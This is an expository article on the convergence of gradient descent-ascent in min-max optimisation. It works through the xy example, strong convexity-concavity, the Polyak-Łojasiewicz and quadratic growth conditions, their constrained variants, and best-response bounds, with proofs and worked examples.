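# Convergence of gradient descent-ascent under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz and quadratic growth conditions, in min-max problems and Markov games

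## What is gradient descent-ascent, and why can it fail to converge?

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is an optimisation method for problems in which one opponent chooses x to minimise a function f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximise it. At each step, both compute the gradient of f in their own variable, the direction in which f rises fastest. The first opponent then moves x a short way against its gradient, and the second moves y a short way along its own. Engineers use GDA and its variants to train generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces fake images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. They also use it to harden classifiers against tampering and to find strategies for games.

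Ordinary gradient descent updates only x, and on a smooth function, a small enough step lowers f unless the gradient is zero. GDA has no such guarantee, because the y player is also trying to raise f. It can circle the solution forever or spiral away from it, even when f is as simple as xy.

### The problem and the two updates

GDA is meant to solve min-max problems, in which we choose x to minimise the largest value that f(x, y) takes over y. One example is training a network to label images while an adversary alters them. Here x is the network's parameters, y contains the changes to the training images, each restricted to a small permitted set, and f(x, y) is the network's average loss on the altered images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treated robust training in this form, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step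 Sizes* (2026) still describes it as the de facto approach.

The outer function Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y) is the minimising player's loss when the opponent responds as well as possible. For the classifier, it is the loss under the worst permitted tampering. The minimum of Φ, written Φ*, is the lowest loss that the minimising player can guarantee.

A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair (x*, y*) from which neither player gains by changing only its own variable:

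f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and y.

At any saddle point x* minimises Φ, but Φ can have a minimum when no saddle point exists. For example, let f = (x − y)², where x and y both range over [−1, 1], x is chosen to minimise f, and y is chosen to maximise it. Φ is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1. But if y = 1, the best choice of x is 1, and the best choice of y then becomes −1.

GDA comes in two forms. In simultaneous GDA both players use the gradient at the old pair:

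x_{t+1} = x_t − η_x ∇_x f(x_t, y_t)
y_{t+1} = y_t + η_y ∇_y f(x_t, y_t)

Here η_x and η_y are the step sizes. In alternating GDA, the second line uses ∇_y f(x_{t+1}, y_t) instead, so the update to y uses the new value of x. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) complain in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* that practitioners mostly use the alternating form, while most of the theory covers the simultaneous form because it is easier to analyse.

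Robust training usually takes several steps in y for each step in x because, by Danskin's theorem, the x-gradient of a continuously differentiable f at a maximising y gives a descent direction for Φ. Neural networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and several ascent steps find only an approximate maximiser, but the worst-case loss still fell consistently in the experiments of Madry and colleagues.

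When both step sizes shrink towards zero at the same rate, the updates approach a smooth curve called the GDA flow, defined by dx/dt = −∇_x f and dy/dt = ∇_y f. The flow is easier to analyze because it has no error from the size of the steps.

Most guarantees require f to be L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. They bound how fast an error, such as the distance to the saddle point, falls. Convergence is linear when each step multiplies the error by at most a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.9, each further decimal digit of accuracy takes about 22 more steps, and in general the number of steps needed to reach accuracy ε is proportional to log(1/ε). Sublinear convergence is slower. For example, if the error falls like 1/t after t steps, each further digit takes ten times as many steps in total.

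### The function xy

Let x and y be single numbers and f(x, y) = xy. The gradient in x is y and the gradient in y is x, so the only saddle point is the origin. Simultaneous GDA with one step size η for both players becomes

x_{t+1} = x_t − η y_t, y_{t+1} = y_t + η x_t.

Square both lines and add them. The cross terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

x_{t+1}² + y_{t+1}² = (1 + η²)(x_t² + y_t²).

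Each step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²), which is more than 1 for every η > 0. With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), the next two points are (1, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.2), at distances 1.005 and 1.01. After 100 steps the distance is 1.64, and after 1,000 steps it is about 145.

A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it. With η = 0.01, the method needs 1,000 steps to turn through roughly the same angle as it did in 100, and the distance still grows by 5%. As η → 0, the method approaches the continuous flow dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x. Along this flow, the derivative of x² + y² is −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the flow circles the origin at a constant distance.

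Giving the players different step sizes does not help here. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) gives a short proof. On xy, one simultaneous step is a linear map with determinant 1 + η_x η_y. For non-negative step sizes this is at least 1, so the steps never shrink areas, which they would have to do to bring every starting point to the origin. The same failure occurs on every bilinear function xᵀBy with B ≠ 0. The paper's remedy is to make one step size negative, so that the determinant is smaller than 1. First x steps forward by h while y steps backward by h, and then the two swap. Each such pair of steps multiplies both coordinates by 1 − h².

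Alternating GDA does somewhat better on xy because its iterates stay bounded, but they still don't converge. With a single step size η < 2 for both variables, it keeps x² − ηxy + y² constant, so the iterates stay on an ellipse around the origin. For η = 0.1 and the same start, their distance from the origin stays between 0.976 and 1.026.

On xy, the alternating iterates cycle around the origin, but their average converges to it. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that the average of the first t alternating iterates approaches the origin at a distance of order 1/(ηt), whereas the average of the simultaneous iterates diverges. Last-iterate convergence, which concerns the pair that the players hold at step t, is stronger than convergence of the average. It implies that the average converges, but the alternating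 iterates on xy show that the converse fails.

The difference matters in practice because the players actually play the last iterate, as Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*. Averaging also loses its justification when f is not convex in x and concave in y. For example, the average of many networks' parameters may not be a sensible network. From here on, "convergence" without qualification refers to the last iterate.

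One can also change the method instead of the function. The extragradient method takes a trial step, then moves from the old point using the gradient at the trial point. Gidel and colleagues show that on xy this multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step. With η = 0.1, the distance falls to 0.61 of its initial value in 100 steps, whereas under simultaneous GDA it grows to 1.64 times its initial value. Anchored GDA adds a pull back towards the starting point that fades with time. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Surina, Suggala and colleagues, 2026) shows that its squared gradient norm falls like 1/t, a sublinear rate, on every smooth convex-concave function that has a saddle point. An AI system at Google DeepMind found the proof and wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The alternative is to keep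 GDA unchanged and ask on which functions it converges.

### What curvature adds

Now let f(x, y) = x²/2 + xy − y²/2. The saddle point is still the origin and the coupling term xy is still there, but f now curves upwards in x and downwards in y. Simultaneous GDA becomes

x_{t+1} = (1 − η)x_t − η y_t, y_{t+1} = (1 − η)y_t + η x_t,

and the squared distance to the origin changes by the factor (1 − η)² + η². At η = 0.1 this is 0.82. After 100 steps the distance has fallen to about one twenty-thousandth of its initial value.

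The terms −ηy and +ηx still rotate the point around the origin, but the current value of each variable is now also multiplied by 1 − η, because each player's own curvature pulls its variable towards zero. This pull is proportional to η, while the outward drift from the rotation is proportional to η², so the pull is stronger than the drift when η is small but not when η is large. At η = 1, the point stays at the same distance from the origin and makes a quarter turn at each step, so it never converges.

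Varying the curvature μ confirms that too little curvature causes the divergence. For f = (μ/2)x² + xy − (μ/2)y², each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by (1 − ημ)² + η², which is below 1 only if η < 2μ/(1 + μ²). At η = 0.1, the method spirals outwards when μ is below about 0.05. The upper limit on η goes to zero as μ does.

The general result is classical. A function is μ-strongly convex in x if, for every fixed y, it lies above each of its tangents by at least (μ/2) times the squared distance:

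f(x′, y) ≥ f(x, y) + ∇_x f(x, y)·(x′ − x) + (μ/2)‖x′ − x‖².

The function f is μ-strongly concave in y if −f satisfies the same inequality in y. If f is L-smooth and has both properties, it has exactly one saddle point, and simultaneous GDA with a suitable constant step size converges to that point at a linear rate from any starting point.

The proof fits in a few lines. Write z = (x, y) and V(z) = (∇_x f, −∇_y f), so that simultaneous GDA with equal step sizes is z_{t+1} = z_t − ηV(z_t). Take two points z and z′ and write down four inequalities: strong convexity and strong concavity at z, then both again at z′. When they are added, every value of f appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and what remains is

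⟨V(z) − V(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ μ‖z − z′‖².

This property is strong monotonicity. At the saddle point z* the vector V(z*) is zero, so −V(z) always has a component that points back towards z*. Expanding the square of one step, and using L-smoothness to bound ‖V(z_t)‖ by L‖z_t − z*‖, gives

‖z_{t+1} − z*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²)‖z_t − z*‖².

Choosing η = μ/L² makes the bracket 1 − μ²/L², a fixed factor below 1. For the flow, half the squared distance to z* changes at the rate −⟨V(z) − V(z*), z − z*⟩, which is at most −μ‖z − z*‖², so the distance decays at least as fast as e^(−μt). For the function xy, V = (y, −x) and ⟨V(z), z⟩ = xy − xy = 0, so the direction of motion is always at right angles to the direction of the solution.

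Convergence can be slow when the coupling is strong. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with f = x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2, for which μ = 1 and L² = 101. The bound holds with equality for this function, and simultaneous GDA at its best step size needs about 460 steps to cut the distance to the saddle point tenfold. At η = 0.1, simultaneous GDA diverges, but alternating GDA converges and, after the first few steps, cuts the distance tenfold about every 22 steps.

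### Where the curvature is missing

Neural networks do not satisfy these assumptions. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function and loss unchanged. If the loss were convex in the parameters, it would be no higher at the midpoint between the two settings than at either one. But at the midpoint the two units are identical, so the network effectively has one fewer unit, and its loss is generally higher.

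In the classifier problem, the loss is also not concave in the adversary's change to the image, so training methods only approximate the inner maximum, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes. Gidel and colleagues note that a saddle point may not exist for GANs.

In sequential games, such as the Markov games of the later sections, a player's expected reward can be neither convex nor concave in its policy, because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. Suppose a player gets a reward of 1 only by choosing correctly in two successive states, which it does with probabilities p and q. Its expected reward is pq, which curves upwards along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and downwards along the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). This happens even when the policy is a plain table of probabilities with no neural network.

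*Convergence rate analysis of the gradient descent-ascent method for convex-concave saddle-point problems* (2022) relaxes only part of the curvature assumption. It studies linear convergence under a growth condition weaker than strong convexity and strong concavity, but still assumes that f is convex in x and concave in y, which excludes neural networks and policies.

In minimisation without an opponent, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires the gradient to be large wherever the value is far from optimal. Gradient descent then converges at a linear rate, even if the function is not convex. Quadratic growth (QG) is a related condition on the values of f alone. In min-max problems, imposing the PL condition on each player does not guarantee that GDA converges, because a steep gradient does not always move the players towards the saddle point. *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence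 of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) constructs a function that satisfies the PL condition in both variables, but on which the flow circles for ever from some starting points.

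## What are the Polyak-Łojasiewicz and quadratic growth conditions?

Let h be an L-smooth function of a vector z that attains its lowest value h*, and call h(z) − h* the gap at z. The function satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition with constant μ > 0 if, for every z,

½‖∇h(z)‖² ≥ μ(h(z) − h*).

It satisfies quadratic growth (QG) with constant μ_Q > 0 if, for every z,

h(z) − h* ≥ (μ_Q/2) d(z)²,

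where d(z) is the distance from z to the nearest minimiser. PL is a lower bound on the slope in terms of the gap, and QG is a lower bound on the gap in terms of the distance. For example, if μ = 1, the gradient has norm at least 2 wherever h is 2 above its minimum, and at least 0.2 wherever h is 0.02 above it.

Under PL, every stationary point (a point with zero gradient) is a global minimiser, because at any other stationary point the left side would be zero and the right side positive. So h has no saddle points, non-global local minima, or plateaus above the minimum value. PL also rules out functions that flatten too quickly near the minimum, such as z⁴. Its slope is 4z³, so half its squared slope is 8z⁶, which drops below any fixed positive multiple of z⁴ as z approaches 0.

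QG also excludes z⁴, as well as functions such as √(1 + z²) that grow only linearly far from the solution. But it does not involve the gradient, so it allows local minima with values well above h*. Both conditions allow h to be nonconvex and to have many minimisers.

Boris Polyak published the PL inequality in 1963 as an example of an assumption under which gradient descent converges linearly. The same year, Stanisław Łojasiewicz showed that every real-analytic function satisfies a similar inequality near each critical point, though possibly with a different exponent. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) introduced the joint name in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, after looking for the assumption that gives the simplest proof of a linear rate for least squares. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), they recall that they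 first called the condition "strong invexity" but found that the name was already taken.

### The rate of gradient descent

L-smoothness gives an upper bound on h at any point z′ in terms of its value and gradient at z:

h(z′) ≤ h(z) + ∇h(z)·(z′ − z) + (L/2)‖z′ − z‖².

Gradient descent with step size 1/L sets z_{t+1} = z_t − ∇h(z_t)/L. Substituting this for z′ gives

h(z_{t+1}) ≤ h(z_t) − ‖∇h(z_t)‖²/(2L).

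By PL, ‖∇h(z_t)‖² is at least 2μ times the gap. Subtracting h* from both sides then gives

h(z_{t+1}) − h* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(h(z_t) − h*).

The ratio κ = L/μ, which is at least 1, is the condition number of h. Each step multiplies the gap by at most 1 − 1/κ, so about κ·ln(1/ε) steps are enough to reduce the gap to ε times its initial value. With κ = 100, reducing the gap tenfold takes at most about 230 steps. Yue, Fang and Lin (2022) proved in *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* that no method using only gradients can improve on the order κ·log(1/ε) for all PL functions.

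This proof works even when h has many minimisers because it tracks the value of h, whereas the earlier proof for strongly convex-concave functions tracked the distance to a unique solution. The second inequality above shows that ‖∇h(z_t)‖² is at most 2L times the gap, so the step length ‖∇h(z_t)‖/L shrinks geometrically along with the square root of the gap. The steps therefore have a finite total length, and the iterates converge to one of the minimisers.

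PL is also necessary for this kind of rate. Suppose every gradient step of size 1/L on an L-smooth function h, from any starting point, removes at least a fraction c of the gap. L-smoothness also bounds h(z′) from below, with −L/2 in place of +L/2, so one step lowers h by at most 3‖∇h(z)‖²/(2L). Hence 3‖∇h(z)‖²/(2L) is at least c times the gap, which is PL with μ = cL/3.

### Why PL implies quadratic growth

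If h is steep wherever it is high, then a point far from every minimiser must be high, because h has to descend steeply all the way to the solution. The gradient flow dz/dt = −∇h(z) makes this precise. Start it at a point z₀ that is not a minimiser. The gap falls at the rate ‖∇h‖², which under PL is at least 2μ times the gap, so the gap tends to zero. Its square root satisfies

d/dt √(h − h*) = −‖∇h‖² / (2√(h − h*)) ≤ −√(μ/2) ‖∇h‖,

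because PL gives ‖∇h‖ ≥ √(2μ)·√(h − h*).

The norm ‖∇h‖ is also the speed at which the flow travels. Integrating over all time therefore gives

√(h(z₀) − h*) ≥ √(μ/2) × (length of the path).

The path has finite length, so it ends at a point, which is a minimiser because the gap has gone to zero. The path is therefore at least d(z₀) long, and squaring gives h(z₀) − h* ≥ (μ/2) d(z₀)², which is QG with μ_Q = μ.

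For h = μz²/2 this is an equality, so the constant cannot be larger in general. Some copies of the 2016 paper print 2μ instead of μ/2, which fails for this function. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, trace the implication to work published in 2000 and prove a local version that needs PL only near a minimiser.

### Two functions that satisfy both conditions

In least squares, h(z) = ½‖Az − b‖² for a matrix A and a vector b. If A is rank-deficient, some direction v has Av = 0, and moving along v leaves h unchanged. Then h has infinitely many minimisers and is not strongly convex. It still satisfies PL. Split the residual Az − b into a part r that lies in the column space of A and a part that is perpendicular to it. No choice of z changes the perpendicular part, so the gap is ½‖r‖². The gradient is Aᵀ(Az − b) = Aᵀr, and its norm is at least σ‖r‖, where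 σ is the smallest non-zero singular value of A. Therefore

½‖∇h(z)‖² ≥ σ²·½‖r‖² = σ²(h(z) − h*),

and PL holds with μ = σ². The smoothness constant L is the square of the largest singular value.

The function h(z) = ½(z₁ + z₂ − 2)² + ½(z₃/2 − 1)² is a least-squares objective with two equations in three unknowns. The non-zero singular values are √2 and ½, so L = 2, μ = ¼ and κ = 8. The minimisers form the line z₁ + z₂ = 2, z₃ = 2. With step size ½, gradient descent solves the first equation in one step, and each step multiplies the error in z₃ by 7/8. After the first step, the gap h − min h shrinks by a factor of 49/64 ≈ 0.77 per step, somewhat better than the guaranteed 0.875. The difference z₁ − z₂ never changes, so the starting point determines which minimiser gradient descent converges to. From (0, 0, 0) it converges to (1, 1, 2), and from (3, 0, 0) to (2.5, −0.5, 2).

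The constant σ² can be tiny, and Karimi and colleagues recall Francis Bach's 2015 objection that a linear rate with a tiny μ can be slower, over any realistic number of steps, than the sublinear rate that gradient descent has on every smooth convex function. For example, if L = 1, κ = 10⁶ and the starting point is at distance 1 from a minimiser, then after 1,000 steps the convex bound, L·d(z₀)²/(2t), guarantees a gap of at most 0.0005, while the PL bound guarantees only that the initial gap has shrunk by about a thousandth.

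The function h(z) = z² + 3 sin² z is not convex, but it satisfies PL on the whole real line. Its slope, 2z + 3 sin 2z, is zero only at the minimiser z = 0. Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2z, ranges from −4 to 8, so L = 8. Around 0, h is convex only for |z| up to about 0.96. A classical local analysis needs strong convexity around the solution, so it would cover only that interval.

Karimi and colleagues give the valid constant μ = 1/32 for this function, but a direct calculation shows that μ can be as large as about 0.176. The PL inequality is tightest near z = ±2.2, where the slope has dropped to about 1.55 in size although h is still about 6.8. The larger μ lowers κ from 256 to about 46, and the guaranteed number of steps per decimal digit from about 590 to just over 100. Gradient descent does much better than either bound. From z = 4 with step size 1/8, it is within 0.004 of the minimiser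 after nine steps, and its smallest steps before the final approach come as it crosses the shallow stretch around z = 2.

The QG constant of the same function is μ_Q = 2, because h(z) ≥ z² with equality at multiples of π. This constant is more than ten times the PL constant. PL implies QG with at least the same constant, but the QG constant can be much larger, so a bound that uses both constants can be sharper than one that uses μ alone.

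### Quadratic growth without PL

The converse implication fails. The retrospective by Karimi and colleagues includes this example:

h(z) = z²/2 − 4z + (3/2) ln(z² + 1) + 4 arctan z.

Its slope is z(z − 2)²/(z² + 1), which is negative for z < 0 and positive for z > 0, except at z = 2, where it is zero. The only minimiser is 0, with h* = 0, and h(z) ≥ 0.095z² for all z, so QG holds with μ_Q = 0.19. But PL fails at z = 2, because the gradient is zero there while h(2) − h* is about 0.84. Gradient descent with step size 1/L, started anywhere to the right of 2, moves towards 2 and never passes it.

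Convexity rules this out, because the tangent at z then lies below h everywhere, including at the nearest minimiser. So h* ≥ h(z) − ‖∇h(z)‖·d(z), which means that the gap is at most ‖∇h(z)‖·d(z). QG bounds d(z) by √(2/μ_Q) times the square root of the gap. Combining the two and dividing by the square root of the gap gives

√(h(z) − h*) ≤ √(2/μ_Q) ‖∇h(z)‖,

which is PL with μ = μ_Q/4. For convex functions PL and QG are therefore equivalent up to a factor of 4 in the constant.

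### Strong convexity and error bounds

Strong convexity implies PL with the same constant. Minimising both sides of the inequality that defines strong convexity over z′ gives h* ≥ h(z) − ‖∇h(z)‖²/(2μ), which rearranges to PL. An older alternative is the error bound condition, which Luo and Tseng introduced in 1993 to study gradient methods. It requires ‖∇h(z)‖ ≥ μ·d(z), so the gradient bounds the distance to the solution instead of the gap. For L-smooth functions it is equivalent to PL, although the constants differ:

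| If h satisfies | then it also satisfies | with constant | under the extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong convexity (μ) | PL | μ | none |
| PL (μ) | QG | μ | none |
| PL (μ) | error bound | μ | none |
| error bound (μ) | PL | μ²/L | h is L-smooth |
| QG (μ_Q) | PL | μ_Q/4 | h is convex |
| QG (μ_Q) | PL, near the minimisers | anything below μ_Q | the second derivatives of h are continuous |

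PL is often easier to work with than the error bound because it does not refer to the set of minimisers, but it can still be hard to verify. The sum of two PL functions need not satisfy PL, whereas the sum of a strongly convex function and a convex one is always strongly convex.

PL constrains the size of the gradient but not its direction. Karimi and colleagues illustrate this with the function r²(1 + ½ sin(θ − 10 ln r)) in polar coordinates, which they constructed with the help of Google's AI model Gemini and call the "toilet flush". It satisfies PL and its only minimiser is the origin, but at some points the negative gradient points away from the origin, so a small gradient step increases the distance to the solution. Gradient descent still converges at a linear rate, because the function value keeps falling even when the iterates move away from the origin.

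The last row of the table is a theorem of Rebjock and Boumal. If h has continuous second derivatives, then PL, QG and the error bound are equivalent near a local minimum, and their constants can be made arbitrarily close by shrinking the neighbourhood. This is because, under QG, h has curvature at least μ_Q in every direction perpendicular to the set of minimisers. The curvature is continuous, so it changes little nearby, and the gradient at a small distance d from the set has size at least about μ_Q·d. Under any of the three conditions, the minimisers also form a smooth curve or surface, without corners or crossings.

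The function with the false stationary point at z = 2 is consistent with this theorem because it satisfies PL near 0 and violates it only farther out. Without continuous second derivatives, the equivalence can fail even locally. Rebjock and Boumal's example, 2z² + z² sin(1/√|z|), satisfies QG because it is at least z², but it violates PL because it has other local minima arbitrarily close to 0.

The local versions are the relevant ones for neural networks, because a standard training loss has stationary points that are not global minimisers and so cannot satisfy PL everywhere. Suppose the loss is ½‖F(z) − b‖², where F(z) contains the network's outputs on the training data, and some parameters fit the data exactly. Then PL holds near those parameters if the Jacobian of F has constant rank there. This generalises the least-squares example.

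### Variables confined to a set

A policy consists of probabilities, so it cannot take arbitrary values. The usual method for a variable confined to a closed convex set Z is projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point of Z. A large gradient does not guarantee progress, because the step may leave Z and the projection then undoes it. For example, if Z = [0, 1] and h has slope 5 at z = 0, the gradient step moves left of 0 and the projection returns the variable to 0.

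Karimi and colleagues therefore replaced the squared gradient norm with a measure of the progress that the set allows:

D(z) = −2L · min over w in Z of [ ∇h(z)·(w − z) + (L/2)‖w − z‖² ].

The w that attains the minimum is the projected gradient step from z. The proximal PL condition is ½D(z) ≥ μ(h(z) − h*) for every z in Z, where h* is now the lowest value of h on Z. If Z is the whole space, the minimising w is z − ∇h(z)/L and D(z) equals ‖∇h(z)‖², so the condition reduces to the ordinary PL condition.

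The earlier proof still works with D(z) in place of ‖∇h(z)‖². L-smoothness gives h(z_{t+1}) ≤ h(z_t) − D(z_t)/(2L), and proximal PL then gives the same factor, 1 − μ/L. *Linear Convergence of the Proximal Gradient Method for Composite Optimization* (Kong, Jiang and He, 2024) derives explicit linear rates for such problems under two versions of PL, one of which uses the length of the projected step. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) shows that proximal PL still implies QG, but with a weaker constant, h(z) − h* ≥ (μ/4) d(z)².

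Because of the boundary, even a function with no curvature can satisfy proximal PL. For example, with L = 1 in the definition of D, the function h(z) = cz on [0, 1] with 0 < c ≤ 1 satisfies it with μ = c/2. This constant shrinks to zero with the slope c, so no single μ > 0 works for all these functions.

The condition holds whenever h is strongly convex. It also holds if h(z) = g(Az) with g strongly convex and Z a polyhedron (a set with flat faces, such as the set of probability distributions over finitely many actions). The first version of the 2016 paper wrongly omitted the requirement that Z be a polyhedron, and this error contributed to its rejection by a conference.

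### Gradient domination

PL bounds the square root of the gap by a multiple of the gradient norm. A weaker inequality, gradient domination, bounds the gap itself:

h(z) − h* ≤ C‖∇h(z)‖ for some constant C and every z.

Some authors also use "gradient domination" for PL or for a family of inequalities with different exponents. Like PL, gradient domination rules out suboptimal stationary points, but it allows much smaller gradients near the solution. If the optimality gap is 10⁻⁶, PL with μ = 1 requires a gradient norm of at least 0.0014, whereas gradient domination with C = 1 requires only 10⁻⁶.

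To find the resulting rate, write a_t for the gap after t steps of gradient descent with step size 1/L. Each step lowers h by at least ‖∇h(z_t)‖²/(2L), which is now at least a_t²/(2LC²). So

a_{t+1} ≤ a_t − a_t²/(2LC²).

The fraction of the gap that a step is sure to remove, a_t/(2LC²), shrinks as the gap does, whereas under PL it is always at least μ/L. Taking reciprocals gives 1/a_{t+1} ≥ 1/a_t + 1/(2LC²), and adding these up over t steps gives

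a_t ≤ 2LC²/t.

With L = C = 1, this bound guarantees a gap of 10⁻⁶ only after two million steps. Under PL with κ = 100 and an initial gap of 1, about 1,400 steps are enough.

The rate can be this slow. On z⁴, gradient descent with a small step size reduces the gap at rate 1/t², and on the flatter function z^(2k) the rate is 1/t^(k/(k−1)), which approaches 1/t as k grows. All of these functions satisfy gradient domination on bounded intervals. So does every smooth convex function that has a minimiser, on any bounded region, because its gap is at most ‖∇h(z)‖·d(z).

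Some nonconvex functions satisfy gradient domination because they are convex after a change of variables. Suppose h(z) = H(c(z)), where c is invertible and H is convex on a bounded convex set of diameter D. If the inverse of c stretches distances by at most a factor of 1/m, then h satisfies gradient domination with C = D/m. Kalogiannis and colleagues use this result for policies in Markov games. If H is also μ_H-strongly convex, h satisfies the stronger PL inequality ½‖∇h(z)‖² ≥ m²μ_H(h(z) − h*), with μ = m²μ_H. On a constrained set, the gradient in both inequalities must account for the boundary, as D(z) does in proximal PL. Adding a strongly convex term to H can therefore replace the 1/t rate with a linear one, but the method then minimises a slightly different function.

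## What do the conditions guarantee in a min-max problem?

Once one player's variable is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary optimisation problem, so the PL condition can hold for one player or for both. The function f satisfies one-sided PL with constant μ_y > 0 if, for every x and y,

½‖∇_y f(x, y)‖² ≥ μ_y(Φ(x) − f(x, y)).

The bracket is the amount that the maximising player could still gain by changing y alone. The function satisfies two-sided PL if, in addition, for some μ_x > 0 and every x and y,

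½‖∇_x f(x, y)‖² ≥ μ_x(f(x, y) − min over x′ of f(x′, y)).

Each constant must work for every value of the opponent's variable, and the maximum and minimum must exist. The function xy fails the second requirement because it has no minimum over x when y is fixed and nonzero.

Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, introduced the two-sided condition with the example

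f(x, y) = x² + 3 sin²x sin²y − 4y² − 10 sin²y.

At x = y = π/2 this function curves downwards in x and upwards in y, the reverse of a convex-concave function. Yang and colleagues nevertheless prove that it satisfies two-sided PL with μ_x = 1/16 and μ_y = 1/14. Their proof goes through the error bound and divides by L where it should use μ²/L, which would give 1/32 and 1/7. The stated constants are still valid, because a direct calculation shows that μ_x can be as large as about 0.176 and μ_y as large as about 1.26.

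The condition also holds for f(x, y) = F(Ax, By), where A and B are any matrices and F is strongly convex in its first argument and strongly concave in its second. Robust least squares is an example, with f(x, y) = ‖Ax − y‖² − λ‖y − y₀‖² and λ > 1. Here x is a linear model's parameters, y₀ is the measured data, and an adversary may replace y₀ with y, subject to the penalty λ‖y − y₀‖².

The function ½xᵀPx + xᵀRy − ½yᵀQy can fail the two-sided PL condition when P is singular, because it is unbounded below in x whenever Ry lies outside the column space of P. *Faster Stochastic Algorithms for Minimax Optimization under Polyak–Łojasiewicz Conditions* (Chen, Yao and Luo, 2023) uses such a function as its two-sided PL test problem, with ten variables per player, P and Q of rank 5, and R of full rank. For almost every y, this function has no minimum over x, so it does not satisfy the condition.

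### How far the best response moves

A best response to x is any y that maximises f(x, ·). As x changes, the best response changes too, and a convergence proof has to bound how fast. Suppose f is L-smooth and satisfies one-sided PL, and let μ_Q be a QG constant of −f(x, ·) that works for every x. Then for any best response y₁ to x₁, there is a best response y₂ to x₂ with

‖y₁ − y₂‖ ≤ (L/√(μ_y μ_Q)) ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

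To prove this, start from ∇_y f(x₁, y₁) = 0. By L-smoothness, the gradient ∇_y f(x₂, y₁) has norm at most L‖x₁ − x₂‖. PL turns this small gradient into a small gap:

Φ(x₂) − f(x₂, y₁) ≤ L²‖x₁ − x₂‖²/(2μ_y).

QG then implies that the squared distance from y₁ to the nearest best response to x₂ is at most 2/μ_Q times the gap, which gives the bound.

PL implies QG with μ_Q = μ_y, so the best response moves at most κ_y = L/μ_y times as far as x. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (Nouiehed, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) gives this bound as κ_y/2, because it takes the QG constant to be 4μ_y. The function bxy − μy²/2 is a counterexample. Its best response, y = bx/μ, moves b/μ times as far as x, but the paper's formula allows only b/(2μ). Chen and colleagues state the correct constant.

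Using a separate QG constant can give a much tighter bound on how fast the best response changes with x. For example, let f(x, y) = −h(y − x), where h(z) = z² + 3 sin²z has PL constant 0.176 and QG constant 2. The y-gradient changes by at most 8 times the change in x. The bound is about 46 using the PL constant alone and about 13.5 using both constants. The best response is y = x, so the true rate is 1.

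QG alone gives a bound. Let d be the distance from y₁ to its nearest best response y₂ to x₂. By QG, f(x₂, y₂) exceeds f(x₂, y₁) by at least μ_Q d²/2. Because y₁ is a best response to x₁, f(x₁, y₂) is no higher than f(x₁, y₁). Moving from x₁ to x₂ therefore increases f(x, y₂) − f(x, y₁) by at least μ_Q d²/2. L-smoothness limits that increase to L‖x₁ − x₂‖d, so d ≤ (2L/μ_Q)‖x₁ − x₂‖. This bound is better than the combined bound whenever μ_Q > 4μ_y, and it gives 8 in the example.

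QG also controls the error in the minimising player's gradient. In GDA this player uses ∇_x f(x, y) at the current y instead of at a best response y*. The two gradients differ by at most L times the distance between y and y*, so for the nearest y*,

‖∇_x f(x, y) − ∇_x f(x, y*)‖² ≤ (2L²/μ_Q)(Φ(x) − f(x, y)).

The error goes to zero as the maximising player's own gap goes to zero. Chen and colleagues also bound the error by κ_y‖∇_y f(x, y)‖, which an algorithm can compute without knowing the best response.

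### Best responses on a constrained set

If y must stay in a closed convex set Y, the gradient at a best response may be nonzero, because the best response may lie on the boundary. Kalogiannis and colleagues show that a bound of the form L/√(μ_y μ_Q) still holds, where μ_y is now the proximal PL constant.

The earlier argument needs one change. Since y₁ is a best response to x₁ on Y, no direction into the set improves f to first order: ∇_y f(x₁, y₁)·(w − y₁) ≤ 0 for every w in Y. The progress measure D for the maximising player at (x₂, y₁) is

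2L · max over w in Y of [∇_y f(x₂, y₁)·(w − y₁) − (L/2)‖w − y₁‖²].

Subtracting ∇_y f(x₁, y₁) from the gradient in the bracket can only make the bracket larger. This leaves a difference of two gradients with norm at most L‖x₁ − x₂‖, so D is at most L²‖x₁ − x₂‖². Proximal PL then bounds the gap as PL did before, and QG again turns the bound on the gap into a bound on the distance.

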